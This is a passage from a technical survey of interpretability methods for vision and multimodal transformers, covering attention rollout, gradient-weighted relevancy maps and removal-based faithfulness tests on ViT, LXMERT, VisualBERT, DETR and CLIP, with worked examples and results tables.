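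These findings are compatible, because attention weights can carry information about which words matter without faithfully explaining a given prediction. But both studies used models with one attention layer, whereas a vision transformer has twelve, each with twelve heads.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights of all layers back to the input. They started from a simplified layer, in which attention mixes the token vectors directly and the skip connection adds the old vectors:

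$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W_l V_l = (W_l + I)\,V_l$$

Here $V_l$ holds the token vectors that enter layer $l$, $W_l$ is the attention matrix averaged over the heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which links each token only to itself. The rows of $W_l + I$ sum to two. Halving them gives the matrix for one layer, and multiplying the matrices of all layers gives the rollout:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \text{rollout} = A_{12}\,A_{11} \cdots A_1$$

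The [CLS] row of this product is the map. A patch's score is the total weight of all the routes by which information could pass from that patch to [CLS], where a route's weight is the product of the weights along it. Suppose that in a two-layer model, [CLS] gives patch 1 a weight of 0.6 in the last layer, and patch 1 gives patch 2 a weight of 0.8 in the first. After halving, this route adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 to the score of patch 2. Raw attention would assign all of it to patch 1. Each row of the product still sums to one, so the scores can be read as shares.

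Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer language transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". To measure each word's importance, they replaced it with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 with rollout. The correlation for raw attention in the first layer was 0.69, presumably because each token there still represents its own word. In the layers between, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.20.

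Rollout's advantage over raw attention was much smaller in a larger language model trained to classify text as positive or negative. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with gradients in that model, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They warned that rollout relies on many simplifying assumptions. For example, it leaves out the MLPs and assumes that half of every token's content comes through the skip connection.

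They also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token. It did as well as rollout on the verb task and slightly better in the comparison with gradients. But its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, which makes it impractical for tests on thousands of images with 197 tokens each.

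Rollout gives the same map for every class because it uses only attention weights. The classes enter in the final linear layer, where the dog logit and the cat logit are different weighted sums of the same [CLS] vector. Replacing that layer's weights with random numbers, the first step of the randomisation check by Adebayo and colleagues, would therefore leave the rollout map unchanged.

The method also ignores the values that attention passes on. A patch can have a large attention weight but contribute almost nothing because its value vector is close to zero. Attention weights are also never negative, so a patch that lowered the dog logit receives a positive score, just like one that raised it.

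Dosovitskiy and colleagues nevertheless used rollout for the example maps in their original vision transformer paper, and concluded from them that the model attends to regions relevant for classification. They judged the maps by eye, which is evidence that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

Rollout remains in use. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which describes training vision transformers towards human patterns of attention, uses it because it combines all the layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges that rollout doesn't distinguish classes, but keeps it as the most direct summary of how the transformer routes information to [CLS]. The paper doesn't apply rollout to Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and has no [CLS] token, so it has no row to read the map from. *GMAR*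 (2025) presents a variant that uses gradients to weight the heads.

### From relevance to a class-specific map

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept the product over layers but replaced the attention weights with class-dependent scores. Their method first passes relevance backwards through the whole network, as in LRP, then combines the relevance of each attention weight with that weight's gradient. The paper appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2021.

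The backward pass starts with a relevance of 1 on the chosen class and 0 on all others, whatever the size of the logit. In layers with learned weights, it considers only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hj})^+}\, R_j$$

This is close to the z+ rule for convolutional networks, but it keeps positive products of activation and weight rather than positive weights. The difference matters because transformers usually replace the ReLU with GELU, a smoother function whose output can be negative. An activation of −0.1 with a weight of −2 contributes +0.2 to the next neuron, but the z+ rule would ignore this contribution because the weight is negative.

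Two operations in a transformer combine two computed inputs without learned weights of their own. A skip connection adds its inputs, and the attention step multiplies the attention matrix by the values. In both cases, relevance has to go to both inputs.

Dividing relevance at a skip connection in proportion to the two contributions preserves the total, but the parts can become very large. Chefer and colleagues show this with the numbers $e^a$ and $1 - e^a$, which always add up to 1. If $a = 5$ and the sum has a relevance of 1, one side receives about 148.4 and the other about −147.4. Both values are useless as relevance scores, and another near-cancellation in a lower layer could make them larger still.

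Multiplication causes a different problem because the rule doubles the total relevance. When an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product depends entirely on both factors, and the rule assigns the product's full relevance to each of them.

To correct both problems, Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevance on each side. If $S$ is the relevance that arrives, and $S_u$ and $S_v$ are the sums that the two sides would receive without correction, then the scores on side $u$ become

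$$\bar{R}^u_j = R^u_j \cdot \frac{|S_u|}{|S_u| + |S_v|} \cdot \frac{S}{S_u}$$

and the scores on side $v$ follow the same formula with $u$ and $v$ exchanged. The two sides now add up to $S$ again, and neither receives less than zero or more than $S$ in total, given that $S$ itself is positive. In a multiplication, each side receives half.

For the skip connection with 148.4 and −147.4, the corrected scores are about 0.502 and 0.498. The scores are no longer extremely large, but the negative side now has positive relevance, almost as much as the other. The correction therefore stabilizes the scores by discarding information about which side counted for the class and which against it. In a full layer with many numbers on each side, the same formula reverses the sign of every score on a side whose sum is negative.

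After the backward pass, every attention weight in every head and layer has a relevance. The method also computes the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each weight. It multiplies the two numbers, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. In a follow-up the next year, Chefer and colleagues specify that negative products are set to zero before averaging, so a negative product in one head can't cancel a positive one in another. Adding the identity matrix accounts for the skip connection:

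$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\left[\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^+\right], \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(12)}\,\bar{A}^{(11)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)}$$

Here $b$ is the layer number, counted from the input, and $\nabla A^{(b)}$ and $R^{(b)}$ hold the gradients and relevances of that layer's attention weights. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads. The map comes from the [CLS] row of $C$. The method discards the entry for [CLS], arranges the other 196 in the 14×14 grid of patches, and enlarges the grid to the image's size by interpolating between neighbouring values.

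If the gradient terms are small compared with the identity, the product is close to the identity plus the sum of these terms. Direct links between [CLS] and a patch then contribute much more than routes through several tokens. In rollout, attention and the skip connection have equal weight in every layer, so indirect routes contribute a lot.

The patch scores in the final map don't add up to the target logit. The method normalises relevance to sum to 1 in the backward pass, and the map uses only the part that reaches the attention matrices. Multiplying by gradients, removing negative products and multiplying the layers together then change the total again. A score of 0.3 for a patch therefore doesn't mean that the patch supplied 30% of the logit. The scores do rank the patches, which is enough for a removal test. Researchers later developed rules that carry a conserved total through to the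 patches.

### An example with two heads and two patches

Suppose one layer has two heads, and [CLS] attends to itself and two patches. To keep the example short, let the relevance of each attention weight equal the weight itself, as Chefer and colleagues did in their follow-up method. The gradients are for the class "dog".

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, head 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Attention, head 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
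| **Average attention** | **0.45** | **0.35** |
| Gradient, head 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Gradient, head 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Product, head 1 | −0.35 | 0.02 |
| Product, head 2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| **Average product, negatives set to zero** | **0.01** | **0.31** |

Plain averaging ranks patch 1 first because head 1 attends to it strongly. But the gradient of the dog score with respect to that attention weight is −0.5, so increasing the weight would lower the score. Gradient weighting removes this contribution and ranks patch 2 first by a wide margin.

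If the gradients for "cat" are the same numbers with opposite signs, plain averaging still gives 0.45 and 0.35, because the attention weights are the same for both classes. Gradient weighting separates the classes because it uses the gradients, and for "cat" it gives 0.175 and 0, which puts patch 1 first.

Because the method sets negative products to zero before averaging, it can't distinguish a patch that lowered the "dog" score from one that hardly mattered. In the example, the two products for patch 1 add up to −0.33, which suggests that the patch counted against "dog" overall, but its relevance score is 0.01.

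The gradient is also limited because it measures the effect of changing each attention weight while the others stay fixed. In the model, the softmax makes the weights in each row sum to one, so more attention to one patch means less to the others.

### Removing pixels from ImageNet photographs

Chefer and colleagues evaluated the maps on ViT-Base with the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. They made a map of each photograph for the class the model predicted. They then masked pixels in order of relevance, from 10% to 90% of the image, and measured the model's accuracy as the masked share increased. They reported the area under the accuracy curve, in percent.

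They compared the method with raw attention, rollout and two forms of LRP. The original form carries relevance all the way back to the image, while partial LRP stops at the last attention layer. Elena Voita and colleagues introduced partial LRP in 2019 to find out which heads of a language transformer matter. The Grad-CAM map for a transformer treats the heads of the last attention layer like the channels of a convolutional network and weights them by their gradients.

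| Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 54.16 | 17.03 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 |
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 |
| LRP | 43.49 | 41.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 |

The new method had the best result on both tests. It led rollout by 3.02 points when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but by only 1.06 points when the least relevant were removed first. With 50,000 photographs, even the smaller difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is a narrow lead over a method that uses no information about the class.

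A likely reason is that most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map can do well in the least-relevant-first test mainly by ranking the background lowest. If the only object is a dog and the model gathers its information from it, a map of where the model gathered information is almost as useful as a map for the dog logit. The test would separate the methods more clearly on photographs of a dog beside a cat, where half of the attended area may belong to the wrong class.

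Chefer and colleagues show photographs containing two different animals, including a dog with a cat and an elephant with a zebra. Only their method and Grad-CAM produced different maps for the two animals, and they judged the Grad-CAM maps unconvincing. These are selected examples, not a measurement over a whole dataset.

They also repeated the removal test with maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one, which differ only when the model is wrong. The method's scores improved to 55.04 and 16.04. The scores for rollout and raw attention can't change, because their maps are the same for every class. LRP scored 43.49 and 41.93, almost the same as before. Its maps hardly depended on the class, as Sixt and colleagues had found for similar rules in convolutional networks.

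The two LRP results are also close to each other, at 1.55 points apart, compared with 37.13 for the new method and 33.05 for rollout. A random ranking would give the same average AUC in both directions, because removing the patches it ranks highest is no different from removing those it ranks lowest. On this model, the original LRP rules therefore ranked patches barely better than chance. Those rules were designed for networks without attention, and Chefer and colleagues applied them without adding their own corrections, so the comparison doesn't establish how well LRP works in general.

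To find out which parts of their method mattered, they tested three reduced versions. One uses the attention weights in place of the gradients. The other two omit the product over layers and use the combined relevance and gradient from a single layer, which is the last layer in one version and the second from the input in the other.

| Version | Least relevant first | Most relevant first |
|---|---|---|
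| Full method | 54.16 | 17.03 |
| Attention weights instead of gradients | 52.88 | 18.23 |
| Last layer only | 52.43 | 18.01 |
| Second layer only | 37.42 | 27.33 |

Most of the method's performance comes from the last layer. Chefer and colleagues concluded that its advantage over earlier methods comes mainly from combining relevance with gradients, because the last-layer version did better than raw attention, partial LRP and Grad-CAM, which all use the same layer. In the least-relevant-first test, however, rollout scored 53.10, higher than all three reduced versions, so the full method's lead there depends on combining all its parts.

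The last layer alone gives surprisingly good results, given how much the tokens have mixed by then. This suggests that in ViT-Base, the token at each position still corresponds to its own patch to a considerable extent, perhaps because the skip connections preserve the original content. The second layer alone gives poor results, probably because [CLS] has gathered little information about the object at that point.

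All these numbers come from one model and one way of removing pixels. The masked photographs still entered the transformer as 196 patches, so the fall in accuracy may partly reflect the masking itself.

### Agreement with object outlines

Chefer and colleagues also compared the maps with object outlines on 4,276 ImageNet photographs from 445 categories. To calculate pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union (mIoU), they counted every pixel that scored above the map's average as part of the object. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the resulting region and the outlined object by the total area they cover. Mean average precision (mAP) uses the pixel scores without a cut-off. All three measures are percentages, and higher is better.

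| Method | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 |
| Partial LRP | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 |
| Rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 |
| Raw attention | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 |

The new method leads again, but a map can match the object's outline well without being faithful. If a model recognises a dog by its head alone, a faithful map loses points for leaving out the body. Chefer and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether a good map should contain all the pixels of the object or only the few places that lead the model to its predicted label. They described their aim as improving results on the field's accepted benchmarks.

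The ranking of the methods also depends on the measure. Partial LRP is 2.77 points ahead of rollout in pixel accuracy, which measures agreement with object outlines. But it is 2.61 points behind rollout in the least-relevant-first removal test, which measures how well a method identifies pixels the model can do without.

Judging a method by its agreement with people can reward the wrong property, as an experiment with text shows. Chefer and colleagues trained BERT, a language transformer, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and compared its relevance scores with passages that people had marked as the reasons for the verdict. Their method again agreed best with the marked passages. Partial LRP highlighted positive and negative words from the same sentence, whichever verdict it was meant to explain. According to Chefer and colleagues, this raised its score, because the annotators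 had been asked to mark whole sentences. Their own method separated positive from negative evidence even within a word. BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and in their maps each half supported a different verdict.

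## Relevancy maps for models that read images and text, 2021–2022

The 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues multiplies the relevance matrices of successive layers. This works when every matrix has the same tokens in its rows and columns, as in a vision transformer or in BERT. It fails for LXMERT, the question-answering model that processes words and image boxes separately before connecting them by cross-attention. When a question of ten tokens attends to 36 boxes, the attention matrix has ten rows and 36 columns, and two such matrices cannot be multiplied. In a follow-up paper at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2021, Chefer and colleagues keep four matrices instead of one and give rules for updating them at each type of attention layer.

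### Four matrices and their starting values

Each matrix records how much one group of tokens has influenced another. Each row represents a token at the current layer, and each column represents a token of the original input.

| Matrix | Rows | Columns | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^{tt}$ | text | text | identity |
| $R^{ii}$ | image | image | identity |
| $R^{ti}$ | text | image | zeros |
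| $R^{it}$ | image | text | zeros |

Before the first layer, each token contains only its own content, so $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ start as identity matrices. The two cross matrices start at zero because no information has passed between the question's words and the image's boxes yet.

The method runs the model forward once and then computes the gradient of the target score with respect to every attention weight. After that, it goes through the attention layers from first to last and updates the matrices. At each layer it combines the heads into a single matrix of gradient-weighted attention:

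$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right]$$

This is the formula of the earlier method with the attention weights $A$ in place of their LRP relevance. It may look like a return to raw attention, but the gradient adds information that attention weights lack. The attention step computes $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ for token $i$. If $y$ is the target score, the chain rule gives

$$A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = (A_{ij} v_j) \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}$$

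The first factor on the right is the content that token $j$ passes to token $i$, and the second measures how the target score responds to changes in what token $i$ receives. A patch with a large attention weight but a value vector close to zero therefore gets almost no relevance, although attention rollout would give it a high score.

### One self-attention and one cross-attention update

When the text tokens attend to each other, the method updates two matrices:

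$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}\,R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar{A}\,R^{ti}$$

Each token's row gains a share of the rows of the tokens it attended to. The second update is needed because words that have already taken in image content pass it on to other words. The same rules apply to self-attention among the boxes, with $t$ and $i$ exchanged.

Cross-attention needs a different rule. When the text tokens attend to the boxes, the updates are

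$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^\top \bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}\,R^{it}$$

The bars on $\bar{R}^{tt}$ and $\bar{R}^{ii}$ denote normalisation. The method subtracts the identity matrix, divides each row of the remainder by that row's sum, and adds the identity back. Gradients usually make the remainder very small compared with the identity, so without this step the mixing in earlier layers would have little effect. After normalisation, a token's own content and the content mixed in from other tokens have equal weight.

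Suppose the text consists of [CLS] and the word "dog", and the image has one box around a dog and another around a lawn. One self-attention layer on each side has the gradient-weighted matrices

$$\bar{A}^{tt} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0.03 \\ 0.01 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar{A}^{ii} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & 0.01 \\ 0.02 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both relevancy matrices start as the identity, so the self-attention rule simply adds 1 to the diagonal entries. In $R^{tt}$, the [CLS] row becomes (1.01, 0.03). Now the text attends to the image. The method first normalises the two matrices. The [CLS] row has a remainder of (0.01, 0.03), which becomes (0.25, 0.75), and with the identity added back it is (1.25, 0.75). If [CLS] has gradient-weighted attention of 0.02 to the dog's box and 0.01 to the lawn's, while "dog" has 0.04 and 0, the update is

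$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.5 \\ 0.75 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.02 & 0.01 \\ 0.04 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.085 & 0.03 \\ 0.135 & 0.03 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the new $R^{ti}$, because the old one was zero. $R^{tt}$ doesn't change yet, because the boxes contain no information from the text. Suppose that in the next self-attention layer, [CLS] attends to "dog" with a gradient-weighted attention of 0.2, and all other entries are zero. The [CLS] row of $R^{ti}$ gains 0.2 × (0.135, 0.03) and becomes (0.112, 0.036). The dog's box now has about three times the relevance of the lawn's, partly because of the information [CLS] received from the word "dog".

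The left-hand factor in the cross-attention rule is odd because, during cross-attention, [CLS] receives only the content of the boxes it attends to itself. Following that content, as rollout does, would give $\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ii}$. The extra factor also credits [CLS] with what "dog" received from the image, in proportion to how much "dog" had earlier taken from [CLS]. In the example, it raises the ratio between the two boxes after cross-attention from 2 to 2.8. Chefer and colleagues justify the rule by the mixing that has already taken place on both sides, but they don't derive this form of it.

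In LXMERT, the self-attention rule applies through the nine text layers and the five image layers, while the cross matrices stay at zero. According to Tan and Bansal, each of the five joint layers that follow applies cross-attention in both directions and then self-attention on each side. LXMERT's [CLS] token belongs to the text, so after the last layer its row in $R^{tt}$ holds the relevance of the words and its row in $R^{ti}$ holds that of the boxes.

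VisualBERT puts words and boxes in one sequence and has no cross-attention, so it needs only one relevancy matrix and the first self-attention rule. The map comes from the matrix row for the token the classifier uses. For question answering, Li and colleagues place a mask token, BERT's marker for a hidden word, after the question and compute the answer from that token's final vector.

### Removing boxes and words from a question

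Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 random samples from the VQA validation set. They computed a map for each sample, then removed the tokens of one modality, either image or text, in order of relevance while keeping all the tokens of the other. At each stage they measured top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's highest-scoring answer, and they summarised the results by the area under the accuracy curve.

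None of the older methods had a rule for cross-attention, so Chefer and colleagues adapted them. For the LXMERT image maps, their version of the earlier method uses only the last cross-attention matrix. Their version of rollout multiplies that matrix by the text and image rollouts. These choices are reasonable, but another team might have found stronger ones.

In the image-token tests, a larger area is better when the least relevant tokens are removed first, and a smaller area is better when the most relevant tokens are removed first.

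| Method | LXMERT, least first | LXMERT, most first | VisualBERT, least first | VisualBERT, most first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 63.24 | 51.10 | 68.40 | 49.90 |
| Earlier method | 61.46 | 52.75 | 68.19 | 49.39 |
| Raw attention | 61.34 | 54.17 | 67.68 | 50.85 |
| Partial LRP | 60.90 | 52.82 | 67.42 | 51.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.08 | 59.21 | 65.89 | 63 |
| Rollout | 58.64 | 57.23 | 67.44 | 58.41 |
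| *Best minus worst* | *4.60* | *8.11* | *2.51* | *13.61* |

On LXMERT, the new method does better whether the most relevant or the least relevant tokens are removed first. Chefer and colleagues report that accuracy held up well even after they removed more than 80% of the image tokens, which leaves about seven of the 36 boxes. On VisualBERT, the new method has almost no lead, and the earlier method does slightly better when the most relevant boxes are removed first, scoring 49.39 against 49.90 (lower is better).

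The least-relevant-first test separates the image maps poorly, especially on VisualBERT, where five of the six methods are within one point of each other. Most questions probably need only a few boxes. Chefer and colleagues note in their supplement that the most relevant box is usually enough for LXMERT to find the answer. Any map that keeps that box until late in the test therefore scores well, however it ranks the others. Li and colleagues found something similar on another task, judging whether a caption is true of a pair of photographs. They trained versions of VisualBERT with different numbers of boxes, and accuracy was 67.4% with 144 boxes per image and 64.8% with nine.

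In an ablation, Chefer and colleagues removed parts of their method, and one reduced version gives a rough idea of the chance level. It keeps only the newest product at each layer and doesn't add it to the previous matrix. On LXMERT's image tokens, this version scored 60.41 when the least relevant tokens were removed first and 60.40 when the most relevant were removed first. The near-equal scores mean that its ranking had no useful information. The full method improves on that level by about 2.8 points in the least-relevant-first test and 9.3 in the most-relevant-first test. Rollout does worse than chance in the least-relevant-first test but better than chance in the other.

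### Why accuracy never reaches zero

The models still answered many questions correctly after Chefer and colleagues removed every image token, because they still received the text of the questions. A question such as "is the tub white?" has two likely answers, so a guess is often right. Tan and Bansal list a system without images that answers 66.8% of yes-or-no questions correctly, 31.8% of questions about numbers and 27.6% of the rest. Its overall accuracy of 44.3% suggests how low the curves can fall, although it is not the same system as LXMERT with its boxes removed.

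The area under the curve has the same limits. LXMERT's accuracy on the VQA test set is 72.5% with intact inputs. If accuracy falls to about 44% without the image, no map can bring the area much below 44 or above 72. The six-point difference between the new method and rollout in LXMERT's most-relevant-first test is about a fifth of that range.

Removing words leaves the model with a photograph and no question, and accuracy can fall further. The text tests therefore separate the methods more clearly in most cases:

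| Method | LXMERT, least first | LXMERT, most first | VisualBERT, least first | VisualBERT, most first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 48.70 | 21.61 | 52.79 | 31.66 |
| Earlier method | 48.24 | 21.68 | 49.68 | 33.91 |
| Partial LRP | 45.15 | 24.22 | 46.51 | 36.85 |
| Raw attention | 38.32 | 32.56 | 46.99 | 36.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.99 | 34.14 | 44.31 | 41.45 |
| Rollout | 32.05 | 39.29 | 40.93 | 40.77 |
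| *Best minus worst* | *16.65* | *17.68* | *11.86* | *9.79* |

The two methods by Chefer and colleagues perform almost equally well on LXMERT's text tokens. Word relevance comes from $R^{tt}$, where both methods use nearly the same self-attention rule, so the cross-attention rule makes little difference.

Another reason to doubt the VisualBERT scores is that Li and colleagues fine-tuned their VQA model on both the training and the validation questions. If Chefer and colleagues used a model fine-tuned the same way, it had already been trained on the correct answers to the 10,000 test questions. It may then have needed less of the image than it would for new questions, in which case even a poor map would do well when the test removes the least relevant boxes first.

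### The removed tokens are detected regions

LXMERT and VisualBERT both get their image tokens from an object detector, which affects what the removal test measures. For LXMERT, Tan and Bansal use Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector whose weights they keep fixed. For each of the 36 boxes, it supplies a vector of 2,048 features and the box's coordinates. LXMERT projects both to the same length and averages them to form an image token. VisualBERT's tokens also combine the visual features of a detected box with other embeddings.

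When Chefer and colleagues remove an image token, they delete one of these vectors. The transformer then runs again on the vectors that remain, but the detector doesn't run again on an altered picture. Three consequences follow:

- The remaining vectors still come from the complete photograph. A deep convolutional network gathers information from a wide area, so the features of one box can include traces of what surrounds it.
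- The deleted pixels may still be present in another token. If one box covers a dog and a second covers only its head, removing the first leaves the head.
- The test can't assess any part of the image that lies outside all the boxes. If the lawn has no box of its own, no map can rank it.

The experiment therefore measures whether an answer depends on a region's token, which isn't quite the same as whether it depends on the region's pixels. It avoids a weakness of the earlier ImageNet tests because it doesn't put masked areas into the photograph. But a short list of boxes may also differ from what the model saw in training. Tan and Bansal set the features of a random 15% of boxes to zero during pre-training, so LXMERT was trained on inputs with missing content. However, they always kept 36 boxes in the sequence and never trained the model on only seven.

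### How much the cross-attention rule contributes

In two further ablations, Chefer and colleagues simplified the rule for $R^{ti}$. Removing normalisation lowered the least-relevant-first area for LXMERT's image tokens from 63.24 to 62.49. Dropping the factors $\bar{R}^{tt}$ and $\bar{R}^{ii}$ and adding only the gradient-weighted attention lowered it to 62.18. In the most-relevant-first test, both simpler versions did slightly better than the full rule, at 50.60 and 50.57 compared with 51.10. These results suggest that the quality of LXMERT's maps depends mostly on accumulating relevance over the layers and little on the exact form of the rule.

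The better evidence for the full rule comes from DETR, a transformer-based object detector. DETR reads no text, but its decoder has one token for each object it might find, and these tokens use cross-attention to attend to the image. Each such token's row gives a map for one detected object. Chefer and colleagues turned the maps into outlines for 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and compared them with hand-drawn outlines using average precision, which is higher when more of the outlines match.

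The full rule scored 13.1, compared with 11.7 without normalisation and 11.5 without the two factors. The earlier method scored 7.2, raw attention 5.6 and rollout 0.1. These scores are low even though Chefer and colleagues left out small objects and accepted an overlap of 0.2 as a match, instead of the usual 0.5. Agreement with outlines also tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. DETR has to find an object's edges to draw a box around it, so a faithful map might well concentrate on those edges and leave the middle dark.

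### The claim that LRP is unnecessary

For a model that uses only self-attention, the new method differs from the earlier one only in omitting LRP. Chefer and colleagues therefore tested both methods on ViT-Base with the same ImageNet removal test as before, using maps for the predicted class and for the correct class.

| Test | Map for | With LRP | Without LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant first (higher is better) | predicted class | 54.16 | 54.61 |
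| | correct class | 55.04 | 55.67 |
| Most relevant first (lower is better) | predicted class | 17.03 | 17.32 |
| | correct class | 16.04 | 16.72 |

Without LRP, the maps are slightly better at identifying unimportant pixels and slightly worse at identifying important ones, with all differences below 0.7 points. On LXMERT, adding LRP to the new method lowered the area under the curve from 63.24 to 62.41 when the least relevant image tokens were removed first, and left it at 51.10 when the most relevant were removed first. Dropping LRP helped most on VisualBERT's text tokens, where it raised the area by 3.11 points when the least relevant words were removed first.

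LRP is also less practical because it needs a special backward rule for every type of layer in the model, while the new method only records the attention weights and their gradients. Chefer and colleagues concluded that researchers should leave LRP out.

The figures support this advice for the method tested, in which LRP only supplies a number for each attention weight and the gradient then determines which numbers count. The gradient already reflects the value vectors and every later layer, so LRP has little to add. The experiments don't compare the new method with an LRP that carries relevance all the way to the image by rules suited to attention, and other researchers later argued for restoring LRP in that form. The new scores, like the earlier ones, don't add up to the target score. A removal test can't show whether a map whose scores did add up would be more informative, because the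 test uses only the order of the tokens.

### Maps for CLIP's similarity score

Because CLIP's words and patches never attend to each other, Paiss and colleagues apply the same method to it with only two matrices, $R^{ii}$ for the image encoder and $R^{tt}$ for the text encoder. Both start as the identity, and both follow the self-attention rule:

$$R^{ii} \leftarrow R^{ii} + \bar{A}_i R^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar{A}_t R^{tt}$$

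The target score is the similarity $s$ between the image and the caption, and the gradients in $\bar{A}_i$ and $\bar{A}_t$ are those of $s$. The relevance scores for the text come from the row of the end-of-text marker. If the image encoder is a vision transformer, the scores for the image come from the [CLS] row. A word split into several tokens receives the highest of their scores.

The caption affects the image map only through the gradient. Let $z$ be the image embedding before scaling, $u$ the same vector scaled to length one, and $w$ the text embedding, also of length one. Then $s = u \cdot w$, and

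$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z} = \frac{w - s\,u}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

The backward pass through the image encoder starts from this gradient. A different caption changes $w$ and therefore the map, although the image encoder's attention weights stay the same. Oddly, if the image and text matched perfectly, $u$ and $w$ would be equal, the gradient would be zero, and every patch would have zero relevance.

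Paiss and colleagues used the text maps to see which words CLIP relies on. They computed the maps for all matching pairs of photograph and caption in the MSCOCO validation set, divided each caption's scores by its highest score, and averaged the results by part of speech. Nouns scored well above adjectives and prepositions. This would explain why image generators guided by CLIP often ignore instructions about position, such as "a vase on a table". CLIP gives a high score to a picture that contains a vase and a table, wherever the two are.

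The maps also show models neglecting individual words. For the prompt "a photo of a strawberry muffin", one generator selected its starting images by CLIP similarity alone, and all of them showed strawberries. The word "muffin" had little relevance in the text maps for these images. The generator then produced images shaped like a strawberry.

To correct such failures, Paiss and colleagues made the relevance scores part of the training objective. In one experiment, they used a technique that learns the wording around a class name from a single labelled photograph per class. With 16 learned vectors and a ViT-B/16 CLIP image encoder, the technique reached 63.66% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 66.73% for hand-written captions. Accuracy rose to 67.09% when they added a term that rewarded relevance on the class name for the correct class and penalised it for the other classes.

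In the portrait-editing task, a similar term raised the relevance of the words "purple" and "hair". Forty-six people rated how well the edited portraits matched the text on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.17 to 2.29. But the portraits kept less of the original person's identity, and that rating fell from 4.13 to 3.51. The study covered only portraits for which the added term had changed the result.

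In a third experiment, which used the image maps, Paiss and colleagues generated pictures from 100 random MSCOCO layouts and rewarded the generator when the relevance for each object lay inside the object's intended box. They checked the pictures with DETR, which is independent of the relevancy maps. DETR's average precision for objects in the right place was 26.2 on these pictures, compared with 8 on those from the better of two systems that used only CLIP similarity. Both systems measured similarity on copies of the picture with everything outside the box blacked out, and one also measured it on the whole picture.

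These gains are good evidence that the maps are at least partly related to CLIP's computation. The measurements came from people, class labels and a separate detector, so the generator couldn't succeed just by producing good-looking heatmaps. But the experiments don't remove patches or words and run CLIP again. The finding about nouns in particular depends on the text maps being faithful. A direct test would be to delete the nouns from one set of captions and the prepositions from another, then compare how far the similarity falls.

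## How patches are removed and what the test shows, from 2021 on

As a direct test of a relevancy map for CLIP, we can remove patches from the image and run the encoder on the rest. The result depends on how we remove a patch, where in the model we remove it, and what we compare the outcome with.

### The least-relevant-first test on CLIP

For one photograph and one caption, the test works as follows:

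1. Run both encoders and record the cosine similarity of the intact pair.
2. Compute the relevancy map for that similarity.
3. Sort the patches from the lowest relevance to the highest. This order stays fixed for the rest of the test.
4. Turn the photograph into tokens, add the position embeddings, and delete the tokens of the lowest-ranked patches. With 196 patches, deleting the lowest 25% removes 49.
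5. Keep [CLS] and the other 147 tokens, each with the position embedding of its original place in the grid.
6. Run the shortened sequence through the image encoder from the first layer to the last, and record its similarity to the same caption.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with larger fractions.
8. Plot the similarity against the fraction removed and compute the area under the curve.

Step 5 matters because the encoder has no other information about where a patch came from. If we renumbered the remaining tokens, a dog's head and paws could end up in the wrong places, and the scrambled layout might lower the similarity.

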